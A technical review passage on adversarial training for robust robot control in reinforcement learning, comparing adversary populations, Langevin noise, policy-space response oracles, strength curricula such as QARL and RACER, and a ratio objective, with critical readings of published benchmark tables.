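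A test for overfitting swapped adversaries between training runs. Each controller played 20 episodes against the adversary from its own run and 20 against each adversary from runs with other random seeds. Controllers trained with one adversary earned high returns against their own and very low returns against the others. Controllers trained with three adversaries kept most of their return after the swap.

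The test may make training against a population look better than it is. Each score is an average over three adversaries, which can hide one that does serious damage. Each adversary also had only about a third of the training data, so all three may have been weak. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries could be weaker, but point out that the same controllers also did better under changed physics.

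Those tests used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. In training, the adversary added at most 0.25 to motor commands that ranged from −1 to 1. The final tests had no adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues set the friction of some body parts to the top of a range and that of the others to the bottom, in eight combinations per robot. The table gives the average and lowest returns over the eight tests, with each test averaged over ten seeds.

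| Robot | Return | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | average | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Hopper | lowest | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 | 1,560 |
| HalfCheetah | average | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| HalfCheetah | lowest | 4,400 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 | 2,800 |
| Ant | average | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |
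| Ant | lowest | 130 | 420 | 210 | 160 | 700 |

On Hopper, training with three adversaries instead of one raised the average return by 75 percent. The gain was smaller on HalfCheetah and negligible on Ant. The lowest returns show less benefit from using a population. On three of the eight Hopper tests, every controller trained with adversaries scored about 600 or less. On Ant, training with a single adversary gave a better lowest return than training with either population, although the difference was smaller than the spread.

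*Domain randomisation* means training on randomly varied physics. In this comparison, the program drew a new mass and friction for every episode, from ranges that included the extreme friction values in the tests. This is a strong baseline. On Hopper, its average return is almost the same as that of training against three adversaries, but its lowest return is 2.6 times as high.

On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did worse than training with no disturbance. Friction in training ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value, and the controller had learned to run well on very slippery ground at the expense of all other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation produced the most robust controller. Its objective is an average over the range, so the controller can do badly in some conditions if it does well enough in others. Training against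 a population of adversaries also uses an average, but an adversary can learn to exploit a weakness that the controller has neglected.

On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries, the most that fit in memory. The average test return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined. The total number of training steps stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population got less data. This is a likely cause of the decline, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

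The method needs little extra computation because the program can process all the adversary networks in one batch. Vinitsky and colleagues report no increase in running time over a single adversary. All their experiments together took about 22,000 processor-hours, or roughly \$180 of rented computing. Repeating them without the search for good settings would cost about \$100.

### Training against the worst few

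Adversaries trained after the controller is frozen give a harder test than swapped ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained fresh adversaries from ten random seeds against frozen controllers. The adversaries applied forces to the body, as in the work of Pinto and colleagues. Dong, Hsu and colleagues compared a uniform population with their method, which concentrates on the most damaging adversaries. The returns below are on a normalised scale.

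| Robot | No adversary | One | Uniform population | Worst few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2D | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The uniform population clearly helped only on Hopper. On Walker2D it was no better than a single adversary, and the controller trained against it had an undisturbed return of 0.43, about half that of a controller trained without an adversary. Concentrating training on the worst few adversaries gave the best result on all three robots, though the spread on HalfCheetah and Walker2D was above 0.2.

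In each round, the method of Dong and colleagues estimates the controller's return against every adversary and updates only the $k$ adversaries that reduce it most. It then estimates the returns again and trains the controller against the $k$ worst adversaries. An adversary that the controller has learned to handle is kept unchanged, and it rejoins the $k$ worst if the controller loses that ability. Updating every adversary in every round gave much worse results on Hopper, perhaps because no old attacks were then kept.

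The theory gives less guidance on how many adversaries a designer needs. The inequality in Dong and colleagues' first theorem is a lower bound on the number of sufficiently different adversaries needed to approximate the worst-case return to within $\varepsilon$. They read the theorem as showing that about $1/\varepsilon$ adversaries are enough, but the true number could be far larger.

Their second theorem covers adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of coming within $\varepsilon$ of the worst case, about 300 draws give a 95 percent chance of including such an adversary. For a network with random weights, the chance per draw is probably much smaller, which is why the practical method trains its adversaries.

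### Random noise in place of a population

Langevin training keeps only one network per player and uses noise to make it wander among good policies. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, add a random term to every gradient step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\xi,\qquad
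\omega\leftarrow\omega-\eta\nabla_\omega J(\theta,\omega)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\xi'.$$

Here $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the weights of the controller and the adversary, $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Against a fixed adversary, and with small steps, the controller's weights keep changing rather than settling at a peak of the return $J$. In the long run they take each value with a frequency proportional to $e^{J/\sigma^2}$, so better policies come up more often. The noisy steps therefore sample from a distribution over policies, and the aim is to find a pair of distributions, one for the controller and one for the adversary, that form a mixed equilibrium.

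A program can't store the whole distribution, so the method averages samples from it. In each round, both players take several noisy steps against the weights the opponent had at the start of the round. The program keeps a running average of each player's weights, $\bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\beta)\bar\theta+\beta\theta$, and ends the round by moving the stored weights toward that average, with $\theta_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\theta_t+\beta\bar\theta$. The samples come from a few neighbouring steps and so probably behave alike, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would be meaningless.

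The settings for the robot experiments leave little time for sampling. The number of inner steps stays at 1 for about 69,000 rounds before rising to 2, and by then the noise has fallen to one thirty-second of its initial size. The method therefore averages over many steps only once the noise has almost vanished. In practice, it seems closer to descent–ascent with gradually fading noise than to sampling from a mixed equilibrium.

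The theoretical claim concerns two-variable games such as $J=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$, which has a saddle point at $(0,0)$. Both slopes are also zero wherever $\theta\omega=\tfrac12$, but these points are false solutions because the controller could do better by moving. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that ordinary continuous-time descent–ascent ends at one of them if it starts with $\theta\omega$ above $\tfrac12$. Noisy updates starting from a false solution lower the expected value of $\theta\omega$ within two steps. With $\eta=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and both variables at 0.71, the expected value falls by about 0.01.

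Kamalaruban and colleagues describe this as moving closer to the equilibrium, but the same noise increases the expected squared distance $\theta^2+\omega^2$, at least until the variables reach the limits of their range. The theorem therefore shows that noise can move the players away from a false solution, but it does not show that they then reach the real one.

Kamalaruban and colleagues blended the controller's and adversary's motor commands as Tessler and colleagues had, giving the adversary a weight of 0.1. They trained on eight MuJoCo robot tasks for 500,000 steps each, with five seeds. When they changed the robots' masses and friction, the paper's plots show that Langevin training generally gave higher returns than ordinary descent–ascent or the extragradient method. It also worked on InvertedPendulum, where the 2019 method had struggled. However, they tried more settings for Langevin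 training, with 24 combinations of noise levels per task against 6 for each baseline. Other groups later retested it alongside newer schedules.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also tested a variant with no adversary and a single noisy step per update, which is ordinary DDPG with noise in the controller's weight updates. Its controllers were comparable to, or better than, those that the baselines had trained against an adversary. Much of the robustness to changed mass and friction may therefore come from the noise rather than the game. This variant needs no more computation than ordinary DDPG, whereas the full method can take up to 15 inner steps per update.

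### Building a mixture from a payoff table

*Policy-space response oracles* build a mixture explicitly, using policies stored from earlier rounds. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, applied this method to disturbances that cannot change abruptly, such as a steady wind. If $p_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, the adversary must satisfy

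$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon .$$

With $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, their usual setting, going from one extreme to its opposite takes ten time steps.

Their algorithm, GRAD, works as follows:

1. Play every stored controller against every stored adversary and enter the average returns in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it for its mixed equilibrium, which gives a probability for each stored policy.
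3. Train a new controller against adversaries drawn from their mixture, and a new adversary against controllers drawn from theirs.
4. Add both new policies to the collection, fill in the missing table entries and return to step 2.

In rock–paper–scissors, if each player starts with only rock, both first learn paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium of the two-by-two table is for both to play paper, so both then learn scissors. At the equilibrium of the three-by-three table, each player chooses each move one third of the time. No response improves on this, so training stops. The players don't cycle because every old policy stays in the table. Extending the table takes more computation as it grows, since a round that starts with $n$ policies on each side adds $2n+1$ new pairings.

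Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, there are finitely many actions, and every new policy is close to a true best response. Each round before equilibrium adds a new deterministic policy, and only finitely many exist, but in the worst case the algorithm has to add them all. With 3 actions and 10 decision points, there are 59,049 such policies. The proof doesn't apply to robots with continuous motor commands, or to training runs that don't get close to a best response.

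Liang and colleagues tested controllers on five MuJoCo robots, training the test adversaries from scratch and reporting the median of ten controllers per method. GRAD's average return was 45 percent higher than the best baseline's against falsified observations that changed gradually. When motor commands were disturbed instead, it led on Humanoid, a simulated human figure, by 40 percent for gradual disturbances and 17 percent for unrestricted ones. The next table shows a variant in which each falsified reading had to stay close to the average of the last ten disturbances. WocaR-PPO, one of the baselines, estimates the worst case without training an adversary.

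| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the alternating baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the robot. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of the mixture from that of longer training. Training took about 20 hours on one V100 graphics processor for the simpler robots and 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid.

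The experiments also exposed a weakness in the test adversaries. Against WocaR-PPO, attackers with a tight limit on abrupt changes did more damage than attackers with a loose one. Tightening the limit only removes options from an attacker, so it cannot lower the true worst-case return. The loosely limited attackers could have done at least as much damage, but their training failed to find the disturbances that would do it.

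### What a mixture guarantees

Suppose that a mixture gives controller $K_i$ the probability $p_i$ and is within $\delta$ of an equilibrium with value $v$. Then, for every adversary $L$ within the budget,

$$\sum_i p_i\,J(K_i,L)\;\ge\; v-\delta .$$

To get this guarantee, the robot must store all the networks and draw one at the start of each episode, and the adversary must not know in advance which one will be drawn. The guarantee covers only the average over draws, so the mixture can still include a controller that falls over every time under one particular disturbance.

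How much a designer loses by deploying a single policy instead of a random mixture depends on the game. In rock–paper–scissors, the worst-case return drops from 0 to −1, the lowest possible. In the wind example, a single policy is better. A controller that leans left or right with equal probability has an average cost of 2 in either wind, while one that stands upright has a cost of 1. The cost is convex in the lean, so the average of two leans does at least as well as choosing between them at random.

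A walking robot could resemble either case. Averaging the commands of two gaits may make it fall, but a more cautious third gait may withstand every push that defeats either of them. Another option is to give the controller memory. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who remembers everything it has seen and done can match any mixture by randomising its actions at each step. The policies in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments had no such memory, so Kuhn's result does not apply to them, and they could not recognise which adversary they were facing.

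Storing old policies also helps a designer choose a single controller. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that turns wind turbines slightly out of the wind so that their wakes miss the turbines behind them. The adversary falsified the measured wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. They compared three schedules: training each new controller against only the latest adversary, training it against all earlier adversaries with equal probability, and updating the controller and adversary at the same time.

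They played the controllers from every round against the adversaries from every round. With the latest-adversary schedule, the controller from round 6 could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer operate with accurate sensors. Training against all earlier adversaries gave better results under both conditions in nearly every round.

Yet the best controller came from the latest-adversary schedule. In its worst match-up, it produced about 8 percent more power than turbines that face the wind, while other controllers produced 32 and 39 percent less. Equal sampling may have given too many episodes to weak old adversaries, which could also happen with a large uniform population. The study tested only two turbines in five conditions without turbulence, and it didn't train new adversaries against the chosen controllers.

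Quick and colleagues chose that controller, which was not the last one trained, because it performed best on average against all the adversaries from its own schedule. Andam and colleagues also used stored attackers for selection, testing candidate controllers against 20 random attackers before running the full set. A designer can select a controller this way after ordinary alternating training by saving a copy of both players every round.

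## Raising the adversary's strength gradually

Adding more adversaries does not help a controller if every one of them can defeat it immediately. A half-trained controller improves by repeating whatever worked slightly better than usual. If the robot falls early in every episode, all its behaviour looks equally bad and the gradient contains little information.

The adversary often gets this far ahead because its job is easier. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that, on machines that are sensitive to disturbance or hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum* (Song and Schneider, 2022) notes that an expert is often needed to keep the adversary from becoming too hard for the learner.

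Keeping the adversary weak throughout training tends to leave the controller less robust. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) mixed the adversary's motor commands into the controller's with a weight of either 0.01 or 0.2. In the training environment, returns with the weak adversary were about the same as with no adversary, while the strong one lowered them sharply on Hopper and HalfCheetah. But when the robot's mass changed, controllers trained with the strong adversary kept more of their return on most tasks.

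Better tracking of the best response doesn't solve the problem, as a small invented game shows. Let $x$ be the controller's skill, and let the adversary choose a push $f$ between 0 and 1. The return is $x-f$ if the skill exceeds the push and 0 otherwise. The worst-case return is then 0 for every skill up to 1, so a controller that starts at $x=0.2$ has a slope of zero against the strongest push. A double loop computes this slope correctly, and the controller stays at 0.2. If the push is capped at 0.1, the slope is 1 and the controller improves. Gradual schedules therefore start with an easier game, even though its gradient is wrong for the final one.

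### Strength on a timetable

The simplest schedule raises the force limit linearly. Sheng, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Curriculum Adversarial Training for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) reran it with 200 rounds of training in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. They kept the limit at zero for the first 40 rounds, raised it linearly until round 160, and then held it at full strength. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) developed a more flexible curriculum for falsified observations.

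A timetable works only if the controller keeps up. In the invented game, suppose the skill grows by 0.01 per round and the limit by 0.02. The limit catches up after 20 rounds, when both are 0.4, and learning stops for good. If the limit grows by only 0.01 per round, it never catches up. On a robot, nobody knows the learning speed in advance, and it differs between random seeds. Schott and colleagues report that most designers choose a fixed strength by grid search, which already requires several training runs per candidate value. With a timetable, designers must also search for when to start and end the increase.

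Liu, Kuang and Wang instead adjust the blending weight automatically during training. Their program measures the distance between the controller's proposed action and the adversary's, compares it with a moving average, and raises or lowers the weight slightly. They write that the attack should weaken when the two actions are close, but their printed formula strengthens it by raising the weight when the distance falls below its average. In either version, the adjustment depends on how different the actions are, not on how well the controller copes with the attack. They report better returns than their baseline under changed physics.

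### Poor aim instead of little force

Reddi and colleagues leave the force limit alone and make the adversary's choices more random. Their method, Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), adds the *entropy* of each policy, a measure of how random it is, to the game:

$$\max_K\min_L\; J(K,L)+\beta H(K)-\alpha H(L).$$

The adversary still lowers the return $J$, but it also gains from acting unpredictably, and its *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between the two. At the solution, it chooses a push $b$ in state $s$ with a probability density proportional to

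$$e^{-Q(s,b)/\alpha},$$

where $Q(s,b)$ is the value to the controller after that push, including the entropy terms. VALT-SOFT uses the same exponential rule to choose false readings. Economists call the solution a *quantal response equilibrium* and interpret the temperature as a degree of rationality, since a player at a high temperature often makes mistakes.

Random pushes can be much easier to withstand than well-aimed ones of the same maximum size. If each push is uniform between $-F$ and $F$ and independent of the others, the average over 100 steps is typically about 6 percent of $F$ in size, because the pushes mostly cancel. Random pushes also restore the missing slope in the invented game. If the push is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the slope of the average return equals the chance that the push is weaker than the controller's skill, which at $x=0.2$ is 0.2 instead of zero.

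Temperature also smooths the abrupt switches that make an adversary hard to track. Suppose an adversary can push only the left or the right foot, and a small change of gait makes the right foot the better target. At zero temperature, the adversary switches completely as soon as the right foot becomes the better target. At $\alpha=0.05$, it switches gradually. It pushes the right foot 12 percent of the time when the controller's value after that push is 0.1 higher than after a left push, half the time when the two values are equal, and 88 percent of the time when it is 0.1 lower.

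### Lowering the temperature while the controller copes

QARL draws the adversary's temperature from a gamma distribution $p_\omega$, which produces only positive numbers. In each round, the program samples several temperatures. The adversary plays and learns at each of them, and then the controller does the same. Both networks receive the current temperature as an input, so one adversary network can play at every strength from weak to strong.

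After each round, the program looks for new parameters $\omega$ that solve

$$\min_\omega D\bigl(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\text{target}}\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\alpha\sim p_\omega}[J(\alpha)]\ge\xi,\qquad D\bigl(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\omega'}\bigr)\le\epsilon .$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\omega'$ denotes the old parameters. The target distribution is close to zero, so optimizing the first expression lowers the temperature. The return constraint permits this only if the controller's expected return stays above a threshold $\xi$, and the last constraint limits the size of each change. The program estimates the return at candidate temperatures by reweighting returns from recent episodes. If the return drops below the threshold, the temperature stops falling or rises again.

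In the invented game, such a rule would raise the push limit only while the controller still earned some reward, so the limit would stop rising if the pushes became too strong for the controller.

The published settings start with a mean temperature of 0.05 and have a target of 0.001. How random the adversary is at the start depends on the scale of the rewards and on how much a single push matters. If one push lowers the later return by 0.5 more than another, an adversary at temperature 0.05 is about 22,000 times as likely to choose it. The first adversary is therefore not always close to random, although Reddi and colleagues describe it as completely irrational.

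With $\epsilon=0.5$, the distribution can move from start to target in roughly a dozen updates if the return constraint never limits a step. In tests on three tasks, a much smaller $\epsilon$ left the adversary too random at the end of training. A much larger one changed the adversary's behaviour so abruptly that the controller couldn't adapt, which slowed the schedule. Reddi and colleagues found that one intermediate value worked on every task.

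The threshold $\xi$ was 10 on most tasks and 5 on Hopper. Episodes in the standard tasks last 500 steps and award at most 1 point per step, so these thresholds mainly prevent a complete collapse. The maze task described below used a stricter threshold of 2,000 out of a possible 2,500.

### Fifteen tasks with ten seeds

The 2023 experiments covered 15 control tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, which is built on MuJoCo, with ten random seeds per method. The table gives the change relative to soft actor-critic (SAC) trained without an adversary. "Robustness" is the return measured without an adversary over grids of changed physical properties such as mass and friction.

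| Schedule | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alternation | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin training | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Linear rise in strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit tied to return | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

"Performance" seems to mean return against a post-training adversary, since Reddi and colleagues say they measure performance that way. But they also attribute the baselines' low scores to "nominal performance", which normally means return without an adversary. If the column shows attacked returns for every method, including SAC, then four of the five adversarial schedules produced controllers that did worse against a fresh adversary than controllers trained without one. The forces in these experiments were deliberately strong, and training under them evidently did more harm than good.

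Results on two tasks fit the explanation that early failures contain too little information. In one version of the cart-pole task, the robot must swing a pole upright and gets no reward until the pole is nearly there. Plain alternation and Langevin training did especially badly on this version, because an adversary that prevents the first success leaves the controller with no reward to learn from. In the maze task, a four-legged robot must cross a zone where the adversary applies a side wind. The robot settled on a poor policy with plain alternation, but with QARL it learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move forward with the others. The controller trained with QARL still reached the goal when the wind was four times as strong as in training.

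The force-limit variant tests whether temperature matters or whether any automatic schedule would work. It uses the same gamma distribution and return threshold, but samples a force limit that starts near zero and grows, and clips the adversary's pushes to that limit. The variant did worse than plain alternation on both measures, although in the maze it was the only baseline that sometimes coped with four times the training wind.

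Clipping may be part of the reason. With a limit of 0.1, an intended push of 0.3 has the same effect as one of 0.8, so the adversary gets no information about which was better. Its network may then be poorly prepared when the limit rises. The controller may also learn habits against a weak but well-aimed adversary that fail against one at full force. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that starting with a weak adversary isn't enough by itself.

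The comparison with the linear rise is harder to interpret because the adversaries differ in other ways. The linear-rise adversary searches for a harmful disturbance by gradient descent at every step instead of using a network. Like the Langevin adversary, it acts through the controller's own motor commands, while the adversaries in plain alternation and QARL push on the body. The low scores of the linear-rise and Langevin methods may therefore come from the kind of disturbance they trained on. Reddi and colleagues compared QARL directly with a linear fall in temperature, but only on two locomotion tasks and only for robustness to changed physics.

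### An adversary that loses by keeping the robot down

Temperature treats all states alike, although a push teaches more when the robot is running than when it is already falling. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed RACER, which makes the adversary's reward depend on the state. They add up how far the robot is past several danger limits,

$$R(s)=\sum_i\beta_iR_i(s_i),$$

where each $R_i$ is zero on the safe side of its limit and grows with the distance beyond it. If the controller earns $r$ at some step, the adversary earns $-(r+R(s))$.

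For the simulated walker, the limits include a torso height of 1.2 and an uprightness of 1. Suppose both weights $\beta_i$ are 1 and the third limit, on speed, is left out. When the robot runs well and earns 0.8, the adversary gets $-0.8$. If the robot lies on the ground with its torso at 0.3, an uprightness of 0 and no reward, an ordinary adversary gets 0, its best possible result. The RACER adversary gets $-(0.9+1)=-1.9$, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the adversary does worse by keeping the robot down than by letting it run well. Huang and colleagues changed the adversary's objective for a similar reason, but they needed a third policy to identify solvable conditions, whereas RACER needs only a list of danger limits.

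The speed limit has a different effect, probably strengthening the attack on a good runner. On the walker's running task, RACER treats any speed above 2 as a risk and penalizes the adversary for it, which adds to the adversary's existing incentive to slow the robot.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the risk term should weaken or strengthen the adversary in risky states, using this task and five seeds. Weakening it gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, and strengthening it made training unstable. When the term weakened the adversary, the robot also spent more of its training time upright and moving. These results are the most direct evidence in these papers that uninformative falls are what hold the controller back.

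RACER's other component addresses disagreement between the two critics. If they predict $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the same state and action, it adds a penalty to their training loss of

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right],$$

where $S$ is the average size of the predictions, $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda=10^{-4}$.

This penalty looks too small to matter. Both critics already train toward the same target $y$, and their ordinary loss can be rewritten as

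$$(q_0-y)^2+(q_1-y)^2=2\Bigl(\tfrac{q_0+q_1}{2}-y\Bigr)^2+\tfrac12(q_0-q_1)^2 .$$

The ordinary loss therefore penalises disagreement with a weight of $\tfrac12$. If the predictions average 45, the new term adds $10^{-4}/180$, which raises that weight by about one part in a million. Wu and colleagues report that removing the penalty hurt the results and that $10^{-4}$ was the best value they tried. But on the walker, robustness scores for $\lambda$ of 0, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ were 214, 239, 264, 205 and 216, with standard deviations of about 46 to 56. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, differences between training runs explain this pattern better than the penalty.

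### The same schedules on four tasks

Wu and colleagues built RACER on the QARL code and reran the earlier schedules on four tasks with five seeds each. The table shows the average return and its standard deviation over seeds. All controllers were tested against a post-training adversary except those in the SAC row, which faced none.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
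|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, not attacked | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 119.1 ± 159.8 | 275.0 ± 62.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| Plain alternation | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Langevin training | 233.3 ± 41.5 | 135.0 ± 215.4 | 227.4 ± 54.1 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| Linear rise | 229.1 ± 23.9 | 144.0 ± 70.9 | 192.5 ± 14.1 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
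| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 190.1 ± 190.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

QARL's advantage over plain alternation has almost disappeared. It leads on Cheetah-Run, trails slightly on Walker-Run and Hopper-Stand, and ties on Cartpole-Balance. These results weaken the claim that raising the adversary's rationality gradually improves worst-case return. They don't contradict QARL's largest earlier gain, which was in robustness to changed physics without an adversary. Wu and colleagues also ran that test but present the results as plots.

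RACER has the highest average in every column, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. On Walker-Run it leads QARL by 46 points, but with five seeds per method, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −22 to 114. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take roughly 17 seeds per method. On Hopper-Stand, both methods' standard deviations are at least as large as their averages, which suggests that a few runs succeeded and the rest failed. On Cartpole-Balance, RACER leads by a quarter of a point, with scores near the maximum of 500.

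Wu and colleagues say that they strictly followed the QARL settings, but their return threshold for Cheetah is 40, instead of the 10 used in the earlier paper. A higher threshold makes QARL wait longer before it strengthens the adversary, so its Cheetah results aren't directly comparable between the two papers.

In both papers, the group that ran the comparison also developed the winning method. This can happen without any unfairness, since a group understands its own method best and develops it on the tasks it later reports. RACER also used danger limits chosen for each robot, while the baselines kept their published settings. QARL did less well when another group ran it, and no other group has yet tested RACER.

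### Making the adversary pay for force

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary without a timetable. Let $J_1$ be the controller's total cost and $J_2$ the total squared force of the disturbance, both discounted over time. Their objective, first published in March 2026, is the ratio $J_1/J_2$, which the controller lowers and the adversary raises. Taking the logarithm gives simple gradients. With $\theta$ for the controller's weights and $\phi$ for the adversary's,

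$$\text{controller: }\frac{\nabla_\theta J_1}{J_1},\qquad \text{adversary: }\frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}.$$

The ratio changes the length of the controller's gradient but not its direction, so in effect it changes only the adversary's behaviour. A harder push increases the ratio only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than the squared force $J_2$. For example, doubling every push quadruples $J_2$, so the cost must more than quadruple for the ratio to increase.

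The controller's formula ignores the controller's effect on the adversary's pushes. Those pushes depend on the state, which depends on the controller, so the controller could in principle lower the ratio by causing larger pushes. In the linear-quadratic game, giving the controller credit for this kind of reduction drove it to the edge of stability. Leaving the effect out makes the formula an approximation, but the formula then no longer rewards the controller for causing larger pushes.

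The ratio creates a different problem when the cost is nonzero even without a disturbance. Suppose a push of size $w$ gives a cost of $c_0+aw^2$. The ratio is then $a+c_0/w^2$, which grows without limit as the push shrinks, so the adversary does best by barely pushing. H-infinity control, which inspired the objective, avoids this by starting the system at rest. Lee and Lee's program adds a constant $e$ to both denominators, and the adversary then pushes harder only if $a>1+c_0/e$. Weak disturbances may then disappear from training, while those that cause a sudden large cost, such as a fall, remain worthwhile for the adversary.

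The experiments used two tasks in which a moving cart balances either one pole or two linked poles, with 20 seeds per method. Only in the two-pole task did a fall end the episode and add 10 to the cost. The tests either applied a constant sideways force to the pole or changed the masses. Neither disturbance adapted to the controller, and Lee and Lee state that the tests are not a worst-case evaluation. The table gives the average cost on the two-pole task; lower is better.

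| Test | Ratio objective | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.90 (random force) |
| Force 2 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 2.54 ± 1.45 (random force) |
| Force 4 | 2.63 ± 0.74 | 5.13 ± 1.47 (plain alternation) |
| Force 6, beyond the training limit of 5 | 7.29 ± 1.20 | 8.01 ± 0.91 (plain alternation) |
| Average over changed masses | 0.89 ± 0.71 | 1.28 ± 1.16 (random force) |
| Light lower pole, heavy upper pole | 6.17 ± 4.07 | 1.65 ± 1.74 (random replacement of actions by the adversary) |

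With a force of 4, the controller trained on the ratio fell in 8 percent of episodes, while those trained with the main comparison methods fell in 54 to 100 percent. These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. At a force of 6, the lead of the controller trained on the ratio is marginal. Its average over changed masses is not clearly different from that of random force.

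The ratio objective did not help on the single-pole task. Its average cost was 1.91 without a disturbance and 34.1 under the largest force, compared with 0.59 and 28.5 for plain alternation, though neither difference was statistically significant. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most when an unrestrained one would cause falls the controller cannot recover from. The results fit that explanation, but they cover only two tasks, which also differ in their physics and training limits.

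The random-force runs are a baseline that the early robot experiments lacked. On the two-pole task, training with random pushes gave lower costs than plain alternation when the controllers were tested with no force, with forces up to 2, and under most mass changes. An adversary that learns without restraint can therefore be worse for training than noise. On the single pole, however, random pushes gave the worst result of all seven methods in the hardest mass test. The ratio method differs from plain alternation in its update schedule as well as its use of a ratio. It updates both players at every time step, while plain alternation trained each in blocks of ten episodes.

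### What the designer still has to choose

None of these schedules finds the right strength entirely on its own.

| Method | What controls the adversary | Main settings chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rise | Training round | Maximum strength, first and last round of the rise |
| Adaptive blending weight | Distance between the two actions | Step size, averaging rate |
| QARL | Controller's return | Maximum force, return threshold, first and target temperature, largest change per update |
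| Force limit tied to return | Controller's return | Maximum force, return threshold, starting distribution, largest change per update |
| RACER, as tested | Robot's state and controller's return | All the QARL settings, which state variables count as risky, their limits, the critic penalty |
| Ratio objective | Cost caused per unit of squared force | Maximum force, a non-negative cost, the added constant |

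The maximum force remains the hardest setting to choose. Reddi and colleagues set it separately for each environment, at 0.0005 for a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, 1 for Hopper and 600 for the maze. They kept it small in sensitive environments because larger forces made the controller collapse completely, so even QARL requires someone to first find a limit the controller can withstand.

When the schedule depends on the return, training can also end before the adversary reaches full strength. If the controller's return keeps falling below the threshold, QARL keeps the temperature high, and the adversary still acts too randomly to be at full strength when training ends. The training return may look good even so, so a designer needs to record the final temperature or force limit with it.

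## Adversaries that choose physical parameters, and comparisons across methods

When a learned adversary fails to hurt a controller, the adversary may have trained badly. Most of this doubt disappears if the adversary can only choose a few physical constants, such as the robot's mass and the floor's friction, before the episode starts. A researcher can then run the finished controller at every point of a grid and take the lowest return. Ten values for each of three parameters make 1,000 grid points, which is manageable, but six parameters would need a million.

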